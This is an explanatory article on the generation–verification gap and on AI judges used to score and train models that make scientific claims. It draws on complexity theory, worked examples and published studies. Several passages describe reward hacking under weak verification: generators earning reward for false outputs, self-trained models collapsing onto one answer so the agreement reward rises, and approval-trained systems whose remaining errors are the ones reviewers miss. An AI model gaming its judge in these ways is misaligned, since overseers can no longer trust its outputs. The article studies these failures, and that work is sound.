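# The generation–verification gap and AI judges of scientific accuracy

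## What is the generation–verification gap, and why do AI judges of science depend on it?

The generation–verification gap is the amount by which verification outperforms generation on the same task. For a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to continue or answer a piece of writing), generation means producing a correct answer, and verification means telling whether a given answer is correct. The gap can be zero or negative. It matters to science because language models can write proofs, research plans and literature summaries faster than specialists can check them, and many developers now use a second model, or another copy of the first, to do the checking. This makes sense only if the checking model can recognise mistakes that the writing model makes.

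A physics question from GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, illustrates the difference between generating an answer and verifying it. The task is to find an energy difference that would let a physicist tell apart two quantum states lasting about 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. The uncertainty relation spreads each state's energy over a range of roughly the reduced Planck constant divided by the state's lifetime, which is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts for the shorter-lived state. A difference well above that, such as 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, is enough. A model that works out an answer is the generator. The person, program or model that then decides whether the answer is correct is the verifier. A language model in that role is an AI judge.

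A judge's verdict can differ from the correct verdict, or ground truth, which has to come from another source, in this case the answer key. In *Weaver*, a system that pools the opinions of many weak verifiers, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen report thirty votes on this question, with 18 for the correct option and 12 for wrong ones. Judges fail some correct answers and pass some incorrect ones, and the share of incorrect answers that a judge passes is its false acceptance rate. Even so, according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines either treat the judge's output as ground truth or apply rough corrections to it.

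### The oversight loop

Developers use AI judges to score the claims or plans that a generator produces. The judge applies either written principles, which are general instructions about what to prefer, or a rubric, which lists specific criteria for the task. Developers then use the scores either to select the output that a user sees or to reward the generator during training.

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, built a loop of this kind for research plans. One model extracted from each of a set of published papers a research goal and a rubric, which listed features that any valid plan for that goal must have. Another model cut the rubric to ten items. The generator, an open model called Qwen-3-30B, was given only the goal and wrote a plan of at most 750 words. A copy of the same model, whose parameters stayed fixed throughout, graded the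 plan. For each rubric item, the copy listed which of seven general guidelines the relevant part of the plan broke, such as the one against overlooked flaws or the one against wasted cost and effort. An item counted as satisfied only if the copy found no violation, and the plan's score was the share of items satisfied. The training algorithm compared eight plans for the same goal and made the generator more likely to write plans like the higher-scoring ones.

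The generator and judge start out here as the same model, so the judge's advantage comes from extra information rather than greater ability. It sees a rubric drawn from a paper whose authors had already done the research, and the generator never sees that rubric. Goel and colleagues attribute their generation–verification gap to this privileged information. They say the ideal evaluation would be to carry out the plans and observe the results, but that this is infeasible for open-ended questions, so they use the judge instead.

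Developers can also use a verifier's scores to select outputs without training on those scores. In best-of-N selection, they sample N outputs and keep the one the verifier scores highest. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, usually sampled 100 solutions to each school-level problem. A larger pool contains more correct solutions, but also more incorrect ones that the verifier may score highly. With their smaller model, accuracy rose until the pool reached about 400 solutions and then began to fall, which they attributed to such incorrect solutions. Training carries the same risk because it rewards any output the judge accepts, even if it is wrong.

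Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, set out three conditions the loop must meet to improve a model. The generator's outputs must vary in quality, the verdicts must separate the better outputs from the worse, and the updated model must reproduce the quality of the outputs that the verdicts favoured. An AI judge of science has to meet the second condition, and developers tend to assume that it will. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) points out that grading is considered the easier task but is still hard for language models, and that researchers have studied it little because they lack human grades on individual criteria.

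### When the judge shares the generator's ignorance

In the example of the two quantum states, the generator might wrongly let the longer-lived state set the limit. It would then calculate a spread of about 7 × 10⁻⁸ electronvolts, ten times too small, and propose an energy difference of 2 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts. A copy of the model that makes the same mistake will accept this answer, but it would also accept the correct answer of 10⁻⁴ electronvolts for the same reason. Since the verdict is "correct" either way, it gives a reader no reason to change their confidence in the answer. A verdict is evidence of truth only to the extent that the judge accepts true claims more often than false ones, and a judge that shares the generator's mistake fails to do this on the questions the mistake affects.

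Having no knowledge has much the same effect as having the wrong knowledge. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented facts to control what a model had read about each one. One such fact was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. A model that has never read about Hoibalbali cannot work out by reasoning whether it cures the disease. The researchers also tested commercial models on real events and found that, for the events with the least coverage, the models could neither give the answer nor recognise it.

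A judge from another developer is more likely to know something the generator doesn't. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that checking helped less when the two models were more alike, and least when a model checked itself. But models from different developers don't make errors independently either. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each scored above 90% on past stock prices, but their errors coincided more than twice as often as chance would predict.

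A judge does not always need to be able to produce the answer itself. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to its start. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), a small model learned to distinguish valid cycles from invalid ones accurately but could not generate a single valid one. Checking a route only requires following it, but checking the energy difference requires the same physics as finding it, so a judge that doesn't know the physics can't usefully check the answer.

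### Three meanings of "easier"

People who say verification is easier than generation may mean that it takes fewer resources, that it is more often correct, or that it provides a signal that improves the generator's output. Any one of these can be true without the others.

Suppose a generator answers 100 hard questions and gets 20 right. A judge passes five of the answers at random and rejects the other 95, without reading any of them. On average, it passes one correct answer and four incorrect ones, and 76 of the answers it rejects are incorrect. Its verdicts are therefore right 77 times in 100 on average, far more often than the generator's answers, and judging this way takes almost no computation. But the judge is useless, because one in five of the answers it accepts is correct, the same proportion as before.

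On an easier set, the generator might get 90 of 100 answers right. A judge that reads carefully might pass 70 of those and two of the ten wrong ones. Its verdicts are right 78 times, less often than the generator's answers, but 70 of the 72 answers it passes are correct, or 97%. Lu and colleagues define verifier gain as the accuracy of the accepted outputs minus the generator's accuracy without the verifier. The gain is about seven percentage points for this judge and zero for the one that does not read.

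An AI judge can be useful even if it requires a lot of computation. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) estimates that a judge that writes out its verdict uses ten to a hundred times as much computation as a single pass in which the model only reads the text. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) tested two ways of solving mathematics problems with a model of eight billion parameters. It compared sampling many solutions and taking the most common answer with having a trained verifier write out 32 checks of each solution. The verifier method needed eight times as much computation to match the first method, and 128 times as much to beat it by 3.8%.

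When AI judges are used to oversee science, their ability to tell true claims from false ones matters most. An expensive judge may still be worth using if the alternative is months of laboratory work, but a judge without this ability is useless however cheap it is. A judge's reported accuracy is little evidence of the ability unless we also know how often the generator was right.

### Four questions about a scientific claim

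Developers also ask judges for different things. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* observes that many judge prompts are about general quality or preference rather than correctness. Even a prompt that includes the word "correctness" does not specify which kind.

Suppose a paper concludes that a spectrometer can separate two energy levels of an atom that are 10⁻⁴ electronvolts apart, and cites an earlier measurement for their lifetimes. A judge can check the logic from the page by working out whether the conclusion follows from those lifetimes. To check the lifetimes against established knowledge, it must recall or look up the values physicists accept. To check source support, it needs the earlier paper, so it can see whether that paper reports those lifetimes. Even if the paper passes all three checks, the judge still hasn't settled the question about the world,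 which is whether a real spectrometer would separate the levels. The motion of the atoms may blur the lines far more than the lifetimes do, or the earlier measurement may have been wrong.

Even in school arithmetic, a correct answer can come from invalid reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues marked solutions by the final answer alone and acknowledged that some reached the right number through flawed reasoning, so their verifier learned to approve a few bad arguments. Recorded knowledge can also become false when the facts change. Davidson and colleagues taught models an invented fact, then trained them further on text that gave a new answer in place of the old. The models gave the new answer when asked for it, but when asked to verify answers, they still accepted the old one as well. The researchers note that new information in the real world rarely comes with an explicit withdrawal of what it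 replaces.

A judge has the most help when checking whether a source supports an answer, because the evidence is in its prompt. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a study of a chatbot that answers students' questions from policy documents, human raters and a GPT-5.4 judge scored the same answers from 0 to 2. The judge matched the raters noticeably better on whether the retrieved text supported the answer than on whether the answer was correct, and it was more lenient than they were on correctness. It gave average scores of 1.67 for support and 1.44 for correctness, while the raters gave 1.63 and 1.24. Agreement on individual answers, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.40 for support and 0.14 for correctness. This was a small study of one chatbot, and its subject was not science.

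### Where the premise comes from

The premise entered the field with models trained to check answers. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI justified their method partly by calling verification "a simpler task than generation in general". Their verifier raised scores about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size would have, but they had trained it on solutions labelled using known answers.

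Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, applied the idea to summaries of texts, where human judgement had to replace an answer key. They argued, by analogy with complexity theory, that recognising errors is easier than avoiding them. This was their response to an objection they raised themselves, that a model that understands a flaw could perhaps have avoided it. To test their claim, they had a model choose the better of two of its own outputs, and they called the improvement a generator–discriminator gap. The gap was positive except where the model could not do the task at all and so had no good output to choose.

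Later the same year, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human labels of harmful outputs with a model that compared responses using written principles, a method now known as AI feedback. Its evidence concerned harmlessness rather than scientific accuracy. Within about a year, researchers had extended the premise from a verifier trained on known answers to a judge that followed general instructions. The verifier's success is weak evidence that such a judge works.

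Song and colleagues formally defined the "generation–verification gap" in 2024 as how much a generator's outputs improve when a verifier's scores are used to filter or reweight them. Davidson and colleagues complain that writers have since used "the" gap to mean quite different things: recognising a fact, checking a computation, and preferring better prose than one could write.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) uses the term in almost the opposite sense. Its gap is the shortfall that arises when a model produces the right answer among its samples but the verifier fails to pick it out. A large gap is therefore a defect here, though it is good news in Song's sense. Saad-Falcon and colleagues sampled the model Llama 3.3 70B 100 times on each GPQA Diamond question. At least one sample was right for 82.8% of the questions, but the most common answer was right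 for only 45.5%, a gap of 37.3 points. Guessing can widen this gap on multiple-choice questions, because enough varied guesses will eventually include the right option. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had a right answer among its samples for 95.2% of the questions, more than the 70B model, but its most common answer was right for only 30.7%.

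## Why should checking be easier than producing, and when is it not?

The best-known argument that checking is easier than producing comes from the theory of computation. *The P versus NP Problem*, from the Clay Mathematics Institute, illustrates it with a guest who wonders whether they know anyone at a party. The guest would have to walk round the room and look at every face, but if the host suggests that they know Rose, the lady by the dessert tray, they can check with one glance. A second argument is that people recognise names they can't recall, and a third is that a verdict is usually just a yes or a no. All three arguments depend on conditions that a scientific claim may not meet.

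### P versus NP

Computer scientists count a problem as easy if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. P is the class of yes/no problems that are easy in this sense. NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate, meaning evidence that a computer can check easily. An example is whether some of the numbers 14, 23, 31, 47, 58, 66, 79 and 92 add up to 171. One certificate is the selection 14, 31, 47 and 79, which anyone can add up. Finding a certificate by trial could mean going through most of the 256 possible selections, and a list of a hundred numbers has about 10³⁰. Better methods shorten the search, but nobody knows one that makes the problem easy for every list.

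Every problem in P is also in NP, because a computer can check an answer by solving the problem again. Most computer scientists believe that NP also contains problems outside P, which would be easy to check but hard to solve. Nobody has proved this, and Scientific American's *The Most Important Unsolved Problem in Computer Science* notes that the Clay Institute has offered a million dollars for a proof either way. *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a blog post, explains that a proof is difficult because it would have to rule out every possible fast method, including ones that do no searching. One such method might try to detect a group of mutually connected points in a network by comparing certain eigenvalues, numbers computed from the network's table of links. That test fails, but a proof has to exclude it and infinitely many others.

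We would learn little about AI judges even from a proof that P ≠ NP. It would show that no method is fast on every instance of certain problems, but the instances people meet in practice might still be easy to solve. It would concern how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, whereas a language model can make a mistake in a check of any length. Most importantly, it would apply only where a certificate exists. Unlike a selection of numbers, most empirical claims, such as "this drug reduces deaths from heart failure", don't contain the evidence needed to check them.

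The asymmetry has been proved in one neighbouring field. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, makes precise the common belief that finding true statements about how a computer program behaves is harder than checking statements someone else has supplied. It proves this within a general model of the tools that do these two tasks.

### Cheap checks depend on knowing a method

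Multiplying two large tables of numbers, or matrices, is laborious, and the obvious way to check a product is to multiply again. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quicker way. Suppose someone claims that A times B equals C, where each inner bracket is one row:

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[2, 0], [1, 2]], C = [[4, 4], [10, 9]]

The claim is false, because the last entry of C should be 8. The checker picks a vector r at random, each entry being 0 or 1 with equal probability, and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is right, the two always agree. With r = (1, 1), Br is (2, 3) and A(Br) is (8, 18), while Cr is (8, 19), so C must be wrong. With r = (1, 0), both products are (4, 10), and the checker misses the error because the column of C that contains the error is multiplied by 0.

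A wrong product passes a single trial with probability at most one half. If the product is wrong, some row of the difference AB − C contains a nonzero number, and one entry of r multiplies that number. Whatever the other entries are, at most one of the two possible values of this entry can make the row's total zero. The probability that a wrong product passes k independent trials is therefore at most 2⁻ᵏ, which is less than one in a million for k = 20. For matrices with a thousand rows and columns, a trial takes about three million steps and the ordinary method of multiplying takes about a billion, so twenty trials take roughly 6% as many steps as doing the multiplication again.

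A checker who doesn't know the trick has to repeat the multiplication, and so has no advantage over the person who did it first. The trick also needs a vector that the person being checked can't predict. Someone who knew that the checker would use (1, 0) could write anything in the second column of C without being caught.

A good method can even supply a certificate for a claim that seems to need an endless search. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) mentions the dual certificates of optimisation theory as an example. Suppose a workshop makes x units of one product and y of another, earns 1 on each unit, and has to keep x + 2y within 4 hours of machine time and 3x + y within 7 kilograms of material. The plan x = 2, y = 1 earns 3. Adding 0.4 times the first limit to 0.2 times the second gives x + y ≤ 3, so no plan within the limits can earn more. The multipliers 0.4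 and 0.2 are the certificate, and a reader who knows what they are for can check them in one line of algebra.

### Recognition, recall and short answers

Psychologists distinguish recall, such as bringing a name to mind, from recognition, such as picking it out of a list. Davidson and colleagues use this distinction to explain why language models may verify facts that they can't produce. They cite theories on which the two abilities use related but partly separate mechanisms. The question "Is Paris the capital of France?" contains the answer as a cue, unlike "What is the capital of France?" Their experiments on invented facts are more relevant than this analogy to whether language models have anything like the human mechanisms. The analogy is also limited, since a cue can only bring back something that the model has learned. Recognition also depends heavily on the alternatives. Davidson and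 colleagues point out that a model will find it much easier to reject "Banana" as the capital of France than to reject "London".

The third argument is that a verdict is one of two words, while an answer is a sequence of words, any of which can be wrong. A model with a 95% chance of getting each word right will get a ten-word answer entirely right only about 60% of the time, if the chances are independent. Davidson and colleagues draw a parallel with statistical learning theory, where learning to separate two classes is generally easier than learning the full distribution of the data in each.

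But a smaller set of possible outputs also makes guessing easier. Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of a verifier that always gives the more common verdict. A short verdict can also take a lot of work to reach. A judge can answer in one word whether a fifty-step derivation is valid, but it still has to follow all fifty steps and can go wrong at any of them.

### One error refutes, but acceptance needs every step

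One false step refutes an argument, so a judge should accept the argument only if every step holds. If a judge passes a sound step 99% of the time and its mistakes on different steps are independent, it will pass a sound fifty-step argument only about 60% of the time. A more lenient judge would pass more sound arguments, but also more flawed ones.

A rejection is also easier for someone else to check than an acceptance. If a judge rejects a proof and points to an error in line 17, the reader can check that line, but to confirm an acceptance they have to go through the whole proof again. NP is asymmetric in the same way, because it requires a certificate for every "yes" and none for a "no". The claim that a proof contains an error has a short certificate. The claim that a proof is correct has one if the author wrote the proof in a formal language such as Lean, so that a program can check each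 step, but an ordinary mathematical proof or a biology paper offers nothing similar. Similarly, a mismatch in Freivalds' check proves that the product is wrong, while a match is only evidence that it is right.

Experiments with language models suggest that accepting correct answers and catching wrong ones depend on different things. Zhou and colleagues used 14 open models and GPT-4o as both generators and verifiers, on 2,347 mathematics problems and about 2,100 questions testing knowledge and verbal reasoning. They measured a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it. Verifiers accepted correct answers more often on easier problems, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how often they caught wrong answers. They caught substantially fewer of the errors made by strong generators than of those made by weak ones. This is a problem for AI judges of science, because the developers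 who most want them have the strongest generators. However, all the problems in the study had known answers, and the strongest models it tested are now old.

### Verifier's law

Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, connected ease of checking with progress in AI. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it, and he predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

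1. People agree about what a good solution is.
2. A checker can assess a solution within seconds.
3. A checker can assess many solutions at once.
4. The check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. The check can rank solutions rather than merely pass or fail them.

One of his examples is the packing problem of finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of unit size. It has all five properties. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that proposes and tests many solutions, has produced new results on problems of this kind.

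Wei says that checking is not always easier than producing. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking the facts in an essay can take longer than writing it. He adds that people can make a task easier to check by preparing in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of tests saves a programmer from reading the code line by line. The checker's advantage then comes from the work of whoever prepared the key or the tests, much as a rubric drawn from a finished paper gives a judge information that the generator lacks.

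A selection effect weakens the evidence for the law. Wei notes that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past decade have the first four properties, and that AI systems have so far solved most of them. But he also says that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular. The record therefore shows that AI systems do well on tasks that are easy to mark, but it provides much less evidence about how they do on other tasks.

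Wei's own scientific example falls outside the law. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. If developers replace the years of observation with an AI judge, the check has three of the five properties, because it is fast, scales to any number of proposed diets, and can rank them. But using a judge doesn't ensure that its scores track what the diet does to people, which is the fourth property and the one the premise is about.

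In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Malireddy and Karmakar (2026) define a verifier as something that is sound, takes few resources to run, and is robust under optimisation, meaning that a generator trained against it can't systematically earn reward for false claims. They tested robustness on small programming tasks in which the generator had to find a hidden sequence of four arithmetic operations. One verifier ran each candidate program. The other was trained on 1,000 labelled programs per task to predict the score from the operations a program contained, without running it. When the first verifier chose the best of 2,048 candidates, the average score rose from 0.08 to 0.83. With the second, the score peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell to 0.10, almost back to where it started. In a larger version of the task, the score with the second verifier levelled off instead of collapsing. The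 second verifier was crude by design, so the experiment shows how the failure happens but not how often a good AI judge would fail.

### The case that evaluation is easier

Leike (2022), *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, gives the broadest defence of the premise. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, is a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. He hoped that AI systems would soon do much of this research while people concentrated on evaluating it, and he argued that evaluation is easier than generation across a wide range of human activity. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they couldn't play in, and buyers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. Employers judge their staff in a small fraction of the time the work takes, and if this judgement were worthless, firms that skipped it would outcompete the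 others.

Academic research is the example closest to an AI judge of science. Leike estimated that a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviewers together spend about 12 hours reviewing it. But when the conference sent the same papers to two separate committees, the committees agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time.

That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, and two committees that picked a quarter at random would agree about 62% of the time. A disagreement rate of 23% also means that each committee would reject nearly half of the papers that the other accepted. The reviewers did better than chance, as Leike says, but their agreement doesn't show that the papers were right, since two committees can miss the same errors. Leike claims only that the principle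 holds for writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS. The comparison of the effort needed to write and to review a paper is also dated. Martin Monperrus, a software researcher, observes that AI can now produce a full paper in minutes, including figures and citations, while each submission still takes a reviewer hours.

Leike also argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, someone who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else that they had, and every developer would have to solve it again from scratch. The same reasoning applies to science in general. Scientists routinely build on one another's results, and they could hardly do so if checking a result always took as much work as producing it.

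Leike acknowledges that checking is sometimes harder than producing. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a given scribble is yours, and easier to encrypt a picture of a dog than to recognise that some scrambled data is one. During his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, an audience member pointed out that anyone can verify a digital signature, but only the holder of a secret key can produce one. This is possible because digital signatures were designed to give the checker something to check with. Leike's discussion of consumer goods contains a similar case. Shoppers can judge a phone by using it, but they need laboratory equipment to judge a nutritional supplement, so low-quality supplements often flood the market. He also left open how much easier evaluation remains when the evaluator gets no feedback from the real world, as when someone must review code that is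 too dangerous to run.

Leike was later more cautious about this kind of task. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) reports that he and his colleagues, by then at Anthropic, spent a good part of 2025 on hard tasks without clear criteria but made little progress. He remains optimistic partly because researchers can still read and understand what the models produce.

### Wentworth's objection and the replies

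John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argues that the intuition rests on a biased sample of problems. NP contains, by definition, problems whose solutions are easy to check. If P and NP differ, checking is easier than producing among problems that are easy to check, which is a much smaller claim than people usually infer. His counterexample is a computer program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop. Similarly, multiplying two big primes takes an instant, but someone who receives only the product may have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors.

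One answer is that the generator should supply more than the output. As the newsletter *Computer Things* explains, a programmer can state that a program stops within N steps, and a checker can then run it for N steps to confirm this. The person who multiplied the primes can supply them. A checker can also reject whatever it can't follow. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches high and get one that is barely over six inches, you can ask for a taller pile instead of finding a better ruler. On this view, Wentworth has shown that no checker can judge every possible output, but people who delegate work don't need one that can.

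Wentworth replied that checking gets hard when something is searching for outputs that will pass. The checker must then be right about every output the search might find, because one bad output that passes is enough to defeat the check. In his view, peer review seems to take little effort because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake. His critics answered that a reasonable chance of catching mistakes is often good enough, and that hard-to-find flaws are usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed them out. A second AI system can therefore search for flaws, and a person can check what it finds. Wentworth doubted that this would always work, since people would tend not to notice flaws they can't recognise. The critics suggested testing this by looking for flaws that take an expert one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm after someone has explained them.

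The critics are probably right about individual flaws, but confirming flaws one at a time never establishes that none are left, which is what someone relying on a scientific claim needs to know. A commenter on Leike's essay *A minimal viable product for alignment* objected that rewarding research that looks promising to a reviewer also rewards research that fools the reviewer. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen without any intent to deceive. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors are concentrated among those they are least likely to catch.

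The two sides differ most over the consequences of rejection. A company can refuse any code that its reviewers don't understand and ask for something simpler. A judge of science that rejected every claim it couldn't confirm would accept few false claims, but it would also reject much good empirical work, because a biologist with a true claim about a drug often can't attach anything that would serve the same purpose as N.

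### Where scientific claims fall

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three things that writers have called the generation–verification gap: factual (recognising facts), computational (checking solutions) and aesthetic (preferring work that one couldn't have produced). Researchers can measure only the factual and computational gaps against a correct answer.

A single paper can involve all of these. In the earlier example of a paper about two energy levels in an atom, the lifetimes taken from previous measurements are a factual matter. Calculating a spread of energies from those lifetimes is computational, though no easier to check than to do. Whether the question was interesting and the explanation clear is closer to an aesthetic matter. A judge could do well on one part and badly on another, and an overall score for the paper would hide the difference.

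The question of whether a real spectrometer would separate the two levels fits none of the three classes. If nobody has tried it, no record contains the answer. A calculation settles it only if its assumptions about the instrument are right, and the answer isn't a matter of taste. Davidson and colleagues say there are "at least" three classes, so their scheme allows for a fourth.

Bowkis and colleagues instead distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts reliably agree on what is correct, from fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, where they may not. On some fuzzy tasks people judge well without being able to say how, as when they recognise a bus in a photograph. On others, human judgement is systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted that light travels through a medium called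 the luminiferous aether, although they had no good evidence for it. Physicists gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. They corrected the mistake by testing and revising their ideas over decades, but Bowkis and colleagues note that this works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

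## How is the gap measured?

Researchers can measure the generation–verification gap only on questions with known answers, because they need those answers to score both the generator and the judge. Most measurements therefore come from mathematics, puzzles and trivia rather than open scientific problems. Even on these tasks, the size of the gap depends on how researchers calculate it and on which wrong answers they ask the judge to reject.

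### The gap as an improvement in accuracy

To write the definition by Song and colleagues as a formula, call the generator G and the verifier V, and give each output a utility of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. J(G) is the expected utility of G's outputs, which in this case is simply G's accuracy. Giving more weight to the outputs that V scores highly produces a new distribution of outputs, G′. The gap is then:

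gap(G, V) = J(G′) − J(G)

The simplest weighting keeps every output whose score reaches a threshold and discards the rest. Suppose a model gives ten answers to a question and four are correct. If the judge keeps five answers, three of them correct, accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, and the gap is 20 percentage points. A judge that kept answers at random would leave accuracy at 40% on average, and one that was more likely to keep a wrong answer than a correct one would produce a negative gap.

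This measure is hard to interpret when the generator is already good. A generator that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one point, and its few remaining mistakes are likely to be subtle. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the room left for improvement and then averages over the questions:

relative gap = average of (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

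In the example, accuracy rose by 20 points out of a possible 60, so the relative gap is one third. The gap and the relative gap can have opposite signs. With one method and threshold, Qwen-1.5 7B had a gap of +0.70 points but a relative gap of −0.35%. This can happen because a small loss on a question that the model nearly always gets right is large compared with the room left for improvement on that question.

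### What Song and colleagues found

Song and colleagues tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. They used base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no further training to follow instructions, because that later training can itself include self-checking and so confuse the results. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer. The main tests were 1,320 school-level problems from a set called GSM8K and 5,000 harder ones from a set called MATH. The researchers compared three ways of judging:

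- In multiple choice, the model labels an answer "Correct" or "Incorrect", and the score is the probability it gives to "Correct".
- In chain of thought, the model writes a short justification and then a yes/no verdict or a mark from 1 to 10.
- In a tournament, the model compares answers in pairs, and the preferred answer in each pair goes through to the next round.

With marks from 1 to 10, the relative gap generally grew with the amount of computation used in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. The ordinary gap showed no such trend. The Qwen-2 models' results on GSM8K illustrate the difference:

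| Parameters | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.2% | 0.6 | 1.6% |
| 1.5 billion | 48.8% | 2.8 | 10.0% |
| 7 billion | 76.4% | 2.0 | 13.7% |
| 72 billion | 81.7% | 2.1 | 14.3% |

Song and colleagues conjecture that each doubling of the computation adds about the same amount to the relative gap. The evidence is mixed. Results from multiple-choice judging were erratic. At one threshold, it gained 7.4 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model and lost 5.6 for the 14-billion one. When the researchers repeated the test on three families of instruction-tuned models, only one family showed the trend, and it contained three models. They also reported results at the thresholds that worked best. A developer couldn't identify these without an answer key, although they varied little between models.

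"Mind the Gap" concludes that small models can't improve by judging themselves, but its results are less clear. Chain-of-thought judging gained less than one point for each of the three weak models it names, but multiple choice gained as much as 4.6 points for one of them, the smallest Qwen-2 model. When different models were paired as generator and judge, the gap grew with the judge's pretraining computation and shrank with the generator's.

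Natural Questions, a set of trivia questions, was one of two tasks with results that the theory of computation would not predict on its own. Song and colleagues used 3,610 of the questions. The Qwen-2 models answered between 6.5% and 41.5% correctly, but no model from any family had a gap of even one point. The researchers had expected this, since recognising a correct fact seems to require the same knowledge as producing it. However, they reported only multiple-choice judging for this task, which was the less reliable method in mathematics.

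The other task was sudoku on a four-by-four grid. Only some of the largest models had a gap on this task, even though sudoku puzzles of arbitrary size are a standard example of a problem that is hard to solve but easy to check. Judging raised the accuracy of the largest Qwen-2 model from 8.8% to 25.8% but did not help the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 model at all, so a problem that is easy to check in theory can still be too hard for a particular model to check. Song and colleagues suggest that most models' pretraining data included examples of people checking mathematics but not sudoku.

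### The gap shrinks with training

Song and colleagues then trained each of four Qwen-1.5 models on the GSM8K answers it had accepted. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every size of model. The answers also became less varied. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model was less likely to get at least one answer right when the researchers sampled many answers to a question. This didn't happen when they selected the training answers with an answer key, but it did when a stronger but imperfect model did the judging, because on some questions the generator settled on a wrong answer that the judge accepted.

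Improvement after training is not a reliable measure of the gap either. After one round, two of the models had improved in accuracy by more than their gaps could explain. The extra improvement came from learning the answer format that the marking program required. Anyone who compared only accuracy before and after training would have attributed that extra improvement to the judge.

Besides using up the gap, training can make the signal used for verification unreliable. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a mathematics model answer each question 32 times and rewarded the answers that matched the most common one. At first the model improved about as fast as one trained with an answer key. But on a set of 17,398 competition problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the reward rose sharply. The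 model had learned to give nearly the same final answer to every question, so its answers agreed perfectly. Agreement had been a useful sign of correctness before training, so a gap measured then would not have predicted the collapse.

### Verifier gain

The verifier gain used by Lu and colleagues, which is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the generator's accuracy, can be calculated from three numbers. Let p be the generator's accuracy, t the share of correct answers that the judge accepts (its true acceptance rate), and f its false acceptance rate. As *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) sets out, answers that are both correct and accepted make up pt of the total, and answers that are incorrect but accepted make up (1 − p)f. The share of accepted answers that are correct is therefore:

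pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Subtracting p and simplifying gives:

verifier gain = p(1 − p)(t − f) / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The gain is positive only if the judge accepts correct answers more often than incorrect ones. It is zero if the generator is always right or always wrong, since the judge then has nothing to separate. Two invented cases show how little the judge's own accuracy reveals:

| | Strong generator | Weak generator |
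|---|---|---|
| Generator's accuracy (p) | 90% | 30% |
| True acceptance rate (t) | 95% | 70% |
| False acceptance rate (f) | 85% | 15% |
| Judge's accuracy | 87% | 80.5% |
| Accuracy of accepted answers | 91% | 67% |
| Verifier gain | 1 point | 37 points |

Out of 1,000 answers from the strong generator, the judge accepts 855 of the 900 correct ones and 85 of the 100 incorrect ones. Its verdicts are right 870 times, but it would have been right 900 times by accepting everything. With the weak generator, the judge accepts 210 of the 300 correct answers and 105 of the 700 incorrect ones. It makes more mistakes than with the strong generator, but because users see only the answers it accepts, it more than doubles the share of the answers they see that are correct.

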